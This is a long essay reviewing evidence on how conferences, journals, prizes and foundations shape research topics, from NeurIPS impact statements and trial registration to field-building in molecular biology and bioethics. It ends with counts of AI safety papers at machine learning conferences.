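In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on good research practice. Authors reported, among other things, whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, though the organisers allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements.

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found an impact statement in only 32.9 per cent of the accepted papers from that year. In 2020, about 90 per cent had included at least an attempt at one. Their software searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so it may have missed some discussions. They checked a dozen of the papers it had passed over and found no omissions, but a dozen is too few to rule out a fair number. Even so,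 many authors seem to have written a statement in 2020 only because they had to.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of these statements. The new instructions were to describe negative effects, but 36 per cent of the statements included positive ones, usually alongside the negative. Authors often attributed the danger to things outside their control, such as malicious users or biased data. Many passed responsibility to the people who would apply the method, to the subfield as a whole or to future research. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26 statements, and had acted on it themselves in only five. In one of those five, they had developed a method that needed less computing power, to limit the environmental impact of training large models.

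The organisers also strengthened the ethics review. Liu and colleagues report that 2021 was the first year in which NeurIPS could reject a paper purely on ethical grounds. This seems to conflict with the four rejections that Prunkl and colleagues report for 2020, unless the organisers also had other reasons for those.

The 96 ethics reviews that became public, on 50 papers, were mostly mild. Two thirds recommended adding something, usually more discussion or documentation. Six recommended removing something, such as an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive. One team agreed to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and explained that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had. This changed the experiment itself, but the team kept its topic.

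These reviews may make the process look gentler than it was, because another 215 papers that went through ethics review were rejected and their reviews remain private. Any evidence that an ethics reviewer helped to stop a line of work would probably be in those private reviews, although most of the papers may have been rejected for ordinary technical reasons.

### Whether anyone changed topic

These studies show that a conference can make thousands of people write a paragraph on social consequences, but none tests whether researchers began to work on different things. Three analysed what authors and reviewers wrote, and the survey covered how authors wrote their paragraphs.

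There are good reasons to doubt that much else changed. Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors write the statement after finishing the research. A university ethics board examines a study before it begins, when researchers can still choose to do something else. The incentive was also tiny. An author lost nothing by writing a careless statement, whereas Myers estimated that it takes about an extra $1 million a year to move a biomedical scientist even a short distance from their usual subject.

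Ethics reviewers were also reluctant to hold one paper responsible for a whole topic. About one review in seven attributed the ethical problem to a wider subfield, and some reviewers used this as a reason not to reject the paper. One wrote that the possible misuse of an image-generation method was not unique to it and should not prevent acceptance. This is fair to the authors, who did not create the subfield, but if reviewers treat every paper this way, they will never reject one because of its topic.

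The best counterargument is that the effects would take years to appear. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that writing statements might eventually produce a generation of researchers who considered consequences when choosing their subjects. Statements were compulsory for only one year, with little guidance, so the lack of visible changes is weak evidence of what a longer experiment would do. An organiser with access to the private reviews could look for such an effect by comparing the later work of authors whose papers reviewers flagged with that of similar authors whose papers were not flagged.

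Asking researchers about risks earlier would not be enough. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British funder that required nanoscience researchers to list their projects' risks when they applied for money. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt the task was beyond their expertise. The applicants who addressed larger effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

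### The rules in 2026

The large conferences have mostly kept the questions without attaching penalties to the answers. In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but no separate impact section. It also reminds reviewers that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should reward authors who are open about possible harms. Ethics reviewers can only advise, though the conference's chairs may reject a paper in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive.

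NeurIPS refuses papers whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. This rule probably keeps out very little, because weapons developers can present their work elsewhere and an author can usually describe a different primary goal. For example, a paper on tracking moving vehicles could present its method as a tool for delivery robots, even if the method could also guide missiles.

ICML has a policy on impact statements for 2026. In recent years its template has supplied a stock sentence for authors who see no particular consequence to discuss, so they can comply without thinking about the question. ICLR only recommends an ethics statement for its 2027 meeting, whose submissions closed in September 2026, and tells authors they don't need one if they see no ethical issues. It does require them to acknowledge its code of ethics and state how they used AI tools.

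Organisers can be much stricter when they want to be. In 2026 the chairs of the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, used detection software to check submissions against the track's policy on AI-written text. According to the NeurIPS June newsletter, they decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4 per cent) without review and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The 178 rejections are many times the number of papers that the whole conference sent to its ethics advisers in 2020. It is easier to agree on what counts as a machine-written paper than on what counts as harmful research, and a flood of machine-written papers threatens the conference itself.

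Disagreement about harm has weakened ethics rules at other computing conferences too. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM received a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used thousands of people's browsers, without telling them, to test which websites were blocked. After a long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Anyone planning a similar study could conclude that it would be published too.

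### When medical journals refused unregistered trials

Medical journals imposed a requirement that took more than adding a paragraph to a paper. Drug companies and academics had often left failed clinical trials unpublished, and they could measure many outcomes and report whichever one looked best. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that their journals would not consider a trial that started after 1 July 2005 unless the people running it had entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until mid-September 2005 to register.

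Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73 per cent in under five months. The timing makes it hard to attribute the increase to anything but the journals. The American law that made registration compulsory for most drug trials came two years later.

The rule worked because companies needed articles in leading journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs, and because the editors acted together, so a company rejected by one journal could not simply submit to another. An editor could also check compliance in a minute by looking up the trial's number. AI conferences have less power over companies, which can post a paper online or release a product without anyone's approval. They have the most power over students and academics, who need accepted papers for their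 careers.

Even this rule worked imperfectly. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials published in leading journals in 2008. Fewer than half had been registered before the trial ended with a clearly stated primary outcome, the main result used to judge the treatment. Among those that had, 31 per cent showed some discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes. Some editors evidently did not check the registrations carefully, or at all.

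The jump in registrations meant that researchers were disclosing more trials, not that they were running more or studying different diseases. But registration may have changed what trials found. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by one NIH institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards.

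Kaplan and Irvin think registration, which began in 2000 when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, is a likely reason that fewer of the later trials looked successful. Earlier researchers had not publicly committed to a primary outcome, so they could choose one after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have looked successful.

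But other things also changed around 2000. Statins and better control of blood pressure had greatly improved ordinary care for heart disease, so a new treatment had to beat a much better alternative. Researchers may also have already found the most effective treatments. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out some explanations, finding that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. But they could not separate registration from the passage of time, because all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones had been registered in advance. Large trials take years, so the first ones published after 2000 must have started before the registry existed. The break also came five years before the journals' rule, so the study is evidence about registration in general and can't show what the editors achieved.

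### Rewarding a kind of work

A venue can also give researchers more reason to do a neglected type of research. Checking whether someone else's result holds up, for example, is useful but has rarely helped anyone's career. In 2026 NeurIPS made a long-running challenge for such reproducibility studies an official conference track. A machine learning journal must accept the papers first, so authors get a second, more prestigious credit for the same work. NeurIPS also added "negative results" to the types of contribution that authors can choose for a paper, and tells reviewers to judge these papers accordingly, although it expects the standard to be high.

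This resembles a targeted grant, except that the organisers offer prestige instead of money. It is too early to know whether it will attract more people to reproducibility work or mainly reward those already doing it. DARPA's shared speech tests also offered recognition, but the most extensive evidence on whether recognition changes a field comes from prizes.

### Prizes and the growth of topics

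A prize could draw scientists to its topic or discourage them from working on it. Ambitious scientists might see it as a sign that the topic is important and can advance their careers, or they might conclude that someone has already done the best work there. Winners also often move on to new subjects, which would take some of the most capable people away from the topic.

In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied what usually happens to a topic after a prize. They collected data on 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to the topics on which that person had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

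For each of these, they found five topics in the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown in almost the same way over the previous ten years. The match had to hold in every one of those years and on six measures, including the number of papers, new scientists and highly cited scientists. For each year *t* after the prize, they calculated the difference

Δ(t) = log Y(t) − log M(t)

where Y is the figure for the prizewinning topic and M is the average for its matches. If the matches publish 100 papers in the tenth year and the prizewinning topic publishes 140, Δ is log 1.4, or about 0.34. Taking the exponential of Δ and subtracting one turns it back into the 40 per cent advantage. After ten years the average advantages were:

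| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with matches |
|---|---:|
| Papers | +40% |
| Citations | +33% |
| Scientists who continue to publish on the topic | +55% |
| New entrants | +37% |
| Highly cited scientists from the whole discipline | +47% |

Forty-six per cent of the new entrants were publishing their first paper. The growth therefore seems to come from both newcomers and established scientists who switched fields, and partly from people staying longer.

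NIH funding is unlikely to explain why topics grow faster after a prize. Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 topics that had NIH grants. Before the prize, these topics had received about the same NIH funding as matched topics without a prize, or slightly less. Their funding stayed level afterwards, but they still grew faster. Universities, companies and other funders may have responded to the prizes in ways the data don't show.

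The more serious objection is that committees choose topics that are about to grow anyway. Suppose two topics have published the same number of papers every year for a decade, and then someone working on the first makes a discovery that raises a dozen new questions. Experts on a prize committee will notice immediately, but the number of papers will take a few years to rise. If the committee then awards the first topic a prize, the two topics will look perfectly matched in the data, and the prize will seem to have caused growth that came from the discovery.

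Two of the study's results fit this explanation. The prizewinning topics began to pull ahead in the first year after the award, when few people could have read the news, changed subject and published. The advantage was also largest when the prize was for recent work, as one would expect if committees were picking topics at the start of a boom. But prizes for recent work might also be better at attracting people, so the second result is consistent with either explanation. Jin and colleagues call the relationship statistical, not causal.

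The study may also link a prize to topics it was not awarded for. If a scientist wins for one discovery but has published ten papers on each of several subjects, the method counts all those subjects as prizewinning. If the prize itself causes growth, including the extra topics should dilute the measured effect, so the true effect could be larger. But if productive scientists tend to work on promising subjects, the extra topics would grow faster even without the prize. And since the database assigns papers to topics by their text, some of the growth may come from researchers relabelling their work.

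In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) avoided part of this difficulty by studying papers that biomedical scientists had published before becoming Howard Hughes investigators, a prestigious appointment that also brings generous funding. The appointment could change the papers' reputation but not their quality. Citations to them rose slightly and briefly compared with similar papers by other scientists. The rise was larger for less well-known scientists and where a paper's quality was harder to judge. The study measures attention to one person's work, which could be quite different from the growth of a topic, but it still makes the 40 per cent figure look more like an upper limit than a best guess.

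Only 60 per cent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches, so despite the study's favourable average, a prize made no visible difference for many topics. An advantage of 40 per cent over ten years is about 3.4 per cent a year, which could matter a great deal in a slow-growing discipline but would be easy to miss in a subject such as machine learning, where the total number of papers has grown much faster.

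### Few top prizes for computer science

If prizes do attract people, computer science has had less of this help than most sciences. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The "Missing Nobels"*, screened about 2,700 international prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious, using expert surveys, news coverage, Wikipedia views, prize money and age. They then compared the number of winners in each field with the number of academics at leading American universities. Physics had about five winners a year for every thousand academics, and computer science about 1.4. None of the 99 prizes was specifically for AI.

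A topic can grow without prizes. The Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, went to three pioneers of neural networks for 2018, and AI researchers shared the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry in 2024. But the field's enormous growth began well before the Nobels and owed far more to results, computing power and high salaries.

Prizes might still be useful for a part of AI that companies have less reason to pay for, such as some kinds of safety research. Agarwal and colleagues show that a new prize can become prestigious fairly quickly. A third of the top 99 began after 2000, and Norway's Abel Prize in mathematics, first awarded in 2003, already ranks seventh. But establishing a prestigious prize has become more expensive. Since 2000, the number of prestigious prizes has risen by about 40 per cent, while the money they pay out each year has doubled.

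Money may not be the most important part of a prize. In Jin and colleagues' study, topics grew more after prizes with money than after those without it, but it made a bigger difference whether the prize honoured recent work or belonged to a single discipline. The Fields Medal in mathematics pays only 15,000 Canadian dollars, yet Agarwal and colleagues rank it fifth among 99 prizes. It is also one of only three on their list for early- or mid-career scientists. Agarwal and colleagues think such prizes do more good, because the winners have more research ahead of them and are usually shorter of funds. Of the 91 prizes that pay money, only four set conditions on how the winner spends it. A founder who wanted more work on a topic could require winners to spend some of the money on new projects on it, much as the Balzan Prizes reserve half for research by younger scientists.

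A prize is a poor way to start a topic, because somebody must already have done work that deserves to win. Its effect also depends on how many people already work on the topic. If a prize did raise the number of papers by 40 per cent, a topic with 50 papers a year would gain 20, about what a few well-funded laboratories could produce, while a topic with 5,000 would gain 2,000.

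## Foundations that set out to build a field

When a topic is too new for prizes to help, foundations have sometimes tried to create a field by paying for everything it lacks. This approach is known as field-building. They fund research projects, fellowships for students, permanent posts, workshops where scattered researchers can meet, journals that will publish their papers, and centres that employ several of them.

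Besides project money, a student who likes an unfamiliar topic needs a supervisor who understands it, somewhere to publish and a reasonable chance of a job. In 1938 Warren Weaver, director of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division, called biophysics "an orphan subject" because able young physicists hesitated to enter a profession with so few permanent posts. To change this, the foundation would have had to endow university chairs, build laboratories and recruit people systematically. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, reports that it was unwilling to do this.

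Building a field depends more on recruiting students than on persuading established scientists to switch. Scientists who switch face the pivot penalty, whereas students have little to give up and may stay for forty years. But students need teachers, so a new field often begins with a few scientists from other fields who train everyone else.

### Weaver and molecular biology

Admirers of field-building often cite molecular biology, which explains life through molecules such as DNA and proteins. Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932, convinced that biology would advance quickly if researchers used the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry. Rees (1987), in *Warren Weaver*, puts his division's budget at roughly $2 million a year, a large part of the money then available for research in the United States. By his retirement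 in 1959, he had given about $90 million to experimental biology. According to FreakTakes, a blog on the history of research, about 80 per cent of the division's budget went to this young field for two decades.

Weaver favoured project grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, which typically paid physical scientists and biologists to apply a new technique together. One grant went to the chemist Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University for biological experiments with heavy water. Another paid the Swedish chemist The Svedberg to develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. The machine spins samples fast enough to separate large molecules. Weaver largely passed over senior American biochemists and funded outsiders, such as physicists, organic chemists and physiologists. Kohler credits this policy with changing the direction of biochemistry, where a new generation able to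 use these tools emerged in the late 1930s. FreakTakes adds that two grantees, Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, recruited talented young people into molecular biology one at a time over many years.

Weaver's programme, which FreakTakes presents as a brave, concentrated bet, was concentrated partly because the foundation's president and trustees narrowed his plans. His first detailed proposal, in 1932, also covered the earth and atmosphere, psychology and probability theory. The president cut most of this, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934, when the Depression had reduced the foundation's income. Kohler thinks the cuts helped by removing subjects that would have distracted Weaver.

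The remaining programme was still broad. Of the 39 projects Weaver had selected by the end of 1934, 16 were in biochemistry and biophysics, and the rest were in physiology, embryology, genetics, hormones and nutrition. The foundation even supported work on "mitogenic radiation", which dividing cells supposedly gave off. Weaver introduced the name "molecular biology" only in 1938, so the 80 per cent presumably includes much research that nobody would now call molecular biology.

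Some of the foundation's advisers disliked the idea. Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for medical research, argued in 1934 that such a programme would tempt scientists into subjects for the sake of grants. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, was more sympathetic but expected decades of slow progress before it produced anything of great importance. He was right about the timing, since James Watson and Francis Crick did not work out the structure of DNA until 1953. *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, a longer FreakTakes account, says that scientists who moved into the field in the mid-1940s still considered it a gamble.

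### Fifteen laureates out of eighteen

The usual evidence for Weaver's success is a count by the geneticist George Beadle in the late 1960s. Beadle identified 18 people involved in molecular biology who had won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965. Fifteen of them had received Rockefeller money, on average more than 19 years before the prize. The Linda Hall Library now gives a higher figure, "all but one" of the 18. Beadle was not a neutral judge, since he had won a Nobel Prize in 1958 and Weaver's division had funded his early work.

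The gap of 19 years is impressive because it rules out the possibility that Weaver simply funded people who were already laureates. But any large and competent funder will have supported many future prizewinners. If the foundation had funded 80 per cent of the able scientists in the area, it would have funded about 14 of the 18 laureates just because of its size. If it had funded only half of them, chosen at random, it would have had less than one chance in 250 of including 15 or more of the laureates, and the count would be strong evidence that Weaver could recognise talent. To know which case is closer to the truth, one would have to count the scientists he turned down and the grantees who achieved little, and his admirers' accounts include neither figure.

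Even if the foundation had chosen only the best scientists, that would not show that its money changed anything, since they might have done the same work with someone else's support. The best evidence that it did comes from Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology. He told Weaver in 1967 that without the foundation's support, which began in 1937, "I would hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology." Delbrück may have exaggerated out of gratitude, but as a physicist with little record in biology, he probably had few other places to apply. He won a Nobel Prize in 1969, too late to be included in Beadle's count.

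Weaver was more modest in a 1936 progress report. He admitted that a considerable part of the money had increased the amount of research without significantly changing its nature or quality. He thought the real success was in certain lines of work that would not have happened without the funding. He named nine scientists as the best evidence, including Linus Pauling and Niels Bohr, but thought even their influence was still more potential than actual.

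Historians have argued about the Rockefeller Foundation's role in molecular biology since 1982, when Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard view. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) summarises Abir-Am's case. Abir-Am accepts that the foundation hastened the study of life in terms of molecules by bringing tools from physics and chemistry into biology, but not that it built the discipline, which in this account emerged only in the 1960s, long after governments had become major funders of science. Four historians published replies. Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* also rejects the idea that the field evolved at random. *Bio-R/evolution in historiographic perspective* traces such disputes to the lack of a shared definition of "molecular biology", which some historians date from the 1930s and others from after the Second World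 War.

Abir-Am and Kohler both think the foundation changed how biologists worked in the 1930s, but they differ over how much of the later boom to attribute to that change. The evidence supports an influence on methods and on some careers, such as Delbrück's, but not the claim in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* that the foundation rooted the new science "almost singlehandedly".

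### Bioethics and the absent doctors

The founders of bioethics had less competition, because American doctors had largely abandoned the subject. Starting in the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that few doctors wanted to spend time on. In the Tuskegee study, for example, government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles and made no authoritative statements of its own. The historian Robert Baker argues that this left a vacuum of moral authority, which theologians, philosophers and lawyers filled.

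Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, adopts Baker's explanation and adds the role of donors. Muehlhauser was working for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for funding research on the risks of advanced AI. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969, hired researchers, ran workshops and started what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote the Belmont Report, an influential statement of principles for research on human subjects, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders together spent $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s.

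In 1972, 94 American medical schools answered a survey about ethics teaching, and none required a course in it. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one. Doctors had not written textbooks because there had been no market for them, so the schools used the bioethicists' book. Generations of medical students therefore learned the bioethicists' principles. Required courses also create teaching posts, which give young scholars a career prospect that Weaver's biophysicists lacked.

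It is hard to say how much of this the foundations caused. Court cases and government commissions also created demand for experts in the 1970s and 1980s. Baker notes that Europe had the same new medical technology, but medical societies in Britain and the Netherlands had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier figures. This comparison supports his explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the vacuum from the effect of the American foundations' money. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he isn't certain. The vacuum probably explains why a fairly small sum had such a large effect.

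The donors may also have influenced the field's content more than they intended. Early bioethicists tended to be more cautious than doctors about new medical techniques, and the laws and court decisions they influenced still matter. A funder who enters a field early is partly choosing whose opinions will become standard.

### Law and economics

Law and economics is the study of legal rules using economics, for example whether a rule on compensation gives people a reason to prevent accidents. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Its best-known history is Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser summarises. Teles gives much of the credit to Henry Manne, an organiser and fundraiser who ran courses lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors. Manne also set up a research centre, a similar course for federal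 judges, and fellowships that helped economics students take law degrees. Sixteen of the 33 fellows found academic posts, mostly in law schools.

In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began funding law and economics programmes at the most prestigious law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had joined, other schools did not want to be left behind, and the foundation funded eight more between 1986 and 1989. Conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the subject from 1985 to 1989. People who entered early found plenty of easy problems. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that a major law review accepted four days after he had the idea. The pivot penalty is an average, so someone who brings a powerful method to a subject that has never used it may do unusually well.

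Conservative donors did much worse at first with the public-interest law firms they funded. These firms covered particular regions and relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised nearly the whole effort in a report for the Scaife Foundation. He urged donors to depend less on business, to organise by issue instead of region, and to compete with liberals for students and ideas at universities. By the 1990s many foundations had moved their money to groups that worked this way. These included the Federalist Society, which organises debates and networks for conservative lawyers and law students, and new, specialised law firms, which won important Supreme Court cases at a much higher rate than the old firms had.

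The two strategies are easier to compare because the donors behind them had much the same aims, but the Supreme Court had also become more conservative in the meantime, so the later firms might have won more cases with either strategy. Companies also had a financial interest in many of the movement's ideas. Muehlhauser warns that the related rise of free-market economics owed much to rich supporters who stood to benefit from it, and that other fields can't count on having such supporters.

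Teles concludes that donors should diversify their funding, learn from failure and trust their own judgement of people more than narrow measurements. FreakTakes draws nearly the opposite lesson about diversification from Weaver, who put most of his money into one field. Both conclusions are reasonable, but each is based on a single success, so neither should be treated as a rule.

The strongest evidence in any of these cases concerns Manne's course for judges, which almost half of federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using published appeals court opinions and about a million criminal sentences. After the course, judges used more economic language, voted more conservatively in economic cases, ruled against regulators more often and gave harsher criminal sentences.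 Judges who chose to attend may already have been changing their views, but this is less likely to explain the results because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, had more applicants than places and admitted people in the order they applied.

The study shows that a short course can change what experienced professionals do, so field-building can work through them as well as through newcomers. But the judges only had to apply some new ideas to the cases already in front of them, which is much easier than giving up their careers or producing original research in a new subject. The study also measures the field's influence on the courts, so it doesn't show how much Manne's work increased the number of scholars in the field.

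### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Donors have also kept fields going for decades without getting them to grow much. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after medicine can no longer help them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. By Muehlhauser's count, companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous, a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. The US government's large nanotechnology programme mostly excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is work of this kind, and the research Drexler wanted did not spread.

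Muehlhauser sees a similar pattern in both cases. Advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly assumed that a lot of money had come with it. These quarrels cut each young field off from the people best able to join it. By one cryonics supporter's account, specialists in the effects of cold on living tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

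The simplest alternative explanation is that the ideas were unpromising. If most chemists believed that Drexler's machines could not work, they had good reason to stay away even if he wrote politely about chemistry. Muehlhauser accepts that this might explain everything. A field can also grow despite conflict with neighbouring fields, as bioethics did although many doctors resented the newcomers. But bioethicists could get their authority from courts, legislatures and medical schools, whereas cryonics and molecular nanotechnology needed laboratory scientists to do the work. Such conflict probably does the most damage when a field has nowhere else to recruit.

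### When a field can sustain itself

A foundation also has to decide when to stop funding a field. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates Weaver's initiative in experimental biology from 1933 to 1951, and FreakTakes says Weaver was willing to leave a field once other funders could continue supporting it.

Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to find out how long this takes by studying ten academic fields that aimed to develop a technology, including AI, fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and experts without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. For every year of each field's history, they recorded which of 29 factors were present, such as early prototypes or a prestigious advocate.

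Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. They took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from the first deliberate work on the technology, a median of 18. The slowest was meat grown from cells. The other two fields had still not succeeded after 31 and 40 years, and leaving them out makes success look quicker than it is. Snodin therefore also used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It keeps the unfinished fields in the calculation for as long as anyone has observed them. By year 26, seven of the ten fields had succeeded, so the method gives the remaining 30 per cent of the weight to the next success, at 63 years:

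mean = 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.1 × 17 + 0.1 × 19 + 0.2 × 26 + 0.3 × 63 ≈ 31 years

The mean for the eight successes alone is 23.5 years. Even 31 years is probably too optimistic for new fields in general, because the calculation assumes that every field succeeds by year 63.

Before becoming self-sustaining, all eight successful fields had more than $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted a high risk of failure. The two unsuccessful fields were molecular nanotechnology, under the name "atomically precise manufacturing", and a programme to repair the damage of ageing. They had also had such money for a decade or more, so money was not enough. Every successful field had an early prototype and no serious opposition from mainstream scientists by the year it became self-sustaining, whereas the unsuccessful fields had opposition and no prototype. A prestigious advocate, public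 familiarity and special interest from governments did not seem necessary.

These findings are useful hints at most. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent only 10 to 20 hours collecting data on a field, and the same person judged both the factors and the year of success. That person may have tended to pick a year in which several factors appeared at once, and Snodin found some sign of this in the data. They also knew the two unsuccessful fields from their own circles, where people are interested in very ambitious and controversial technologies. The opposition and missing prototypes in those fields may therefore reflect how they found these cases more than why fields fail.

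### The fields nobody remembers

Muehlhauser's main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these often work. His typical example is American geriatrics, the medical care of old people. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million for training, research, new centres and courses in geriatrics. It also worked with grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave every medical school a reason to teach the subject. Some grants had disappointing results, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation's grants.

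"Often" is hard to quantify. Muehlhauser picked cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk and partly because they had good histories, and people write more histories of fields that succeeded. Suppose foundations had tried to build 100 fields and ten had flourished. A historian of those ten would find fellowships, workshops and centres in all of them and might conclude that these methods work, even though the other 90 could have had the same. Cryonics and nanotechnology are poor examples of the missing failures, because both are famous and still have advocates. A typical failure is more likely to be a small programme that ran for five years, produced some decent papers and ended when a new director arrived. Snodin and Kinniment looked for fields that had made some progress and then stalled, and found them hard to identify.

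Researchers could estimate the success rate by listing every field that a group of foundations set out to build in, say, the 1970s, before looking at what became of each field. The Rockefeller Foundation would be a good case for an earlier period, because its archive covers psychiatry, sex research and earth science as well as molecular biology, and its officers were choosing among all of these in the same few years.

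## How AI safety grew inside machine learning

Open Philanthropy hoped Muehlhauser's histories would help it build a field of research on the risks of advanced AI. That field has since grown from a handful of papers a year at the main machine learning conferences to about a thousand. Funders wanted this growth and paid for some of it, but AI systems also became far more capable in the same years, which would have drawn attention to their risks anyway.

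### From nine papers to 999

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives the fullest count, covering all 55,794 main-conference papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards, except those for NeurIPS 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

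| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The conferences accepted 9 safety papers out of 2,701 in 2019 and 999 out of 11,979 in 2026. Safety papers increased 111-fold while all other papers increased about fourfold, so safety's share rose about 25-fold. If the share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

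The 111-fold and 25-fold increases are uncertain because they start from only nine papers in 2019. If the model missed another nine safety papers that year, both multiples would halve. The jump between 2023 and 2024 is less likely to be an error because it is based on hundreds of papers. The 2026 count is too low because it doesn't yet include NeurIPS, which accepted about 5,300 papers in 2025. A similar number in 2026, with the same share of safety papers, would add more than 400. The 2026 share is probably about right, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

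The count also leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so it is a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the size of the field. But preprints show a similar rise. A search of the preprint server arXiv for safety phrases finds 351 papers from 2021, 890 from 2023 and 3,813 from 2025. AI tools have probably made papers on every subject quicker to write, which is another reason to trust the share more than the count.

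### Where the boundary lies

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including some on language processing and on ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025, and the share again rose fastest between 2023 and 2024. This result is not fully independent of the earlier one, because Silva used newer versions of the same DeepSeek model and almost the same four classes. Silva also checked the labels against a model from another company. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics, but agreed less well about whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main goals.

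A different definition changes the picture a great deal. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, searched for papers containing any of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. They were left with 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety keywords. Their idea of safety includes making any AI system robust, getting it to report its own uncertainty, and explaining its outputs. Silva found 1,882 of the papers they had classed as safety and looked up where the narrower definition put them:

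| Silva's class | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
|---|---:|
| General machine learning | 32% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31% |
| Safety | 27% |
| Ethics | 10% |

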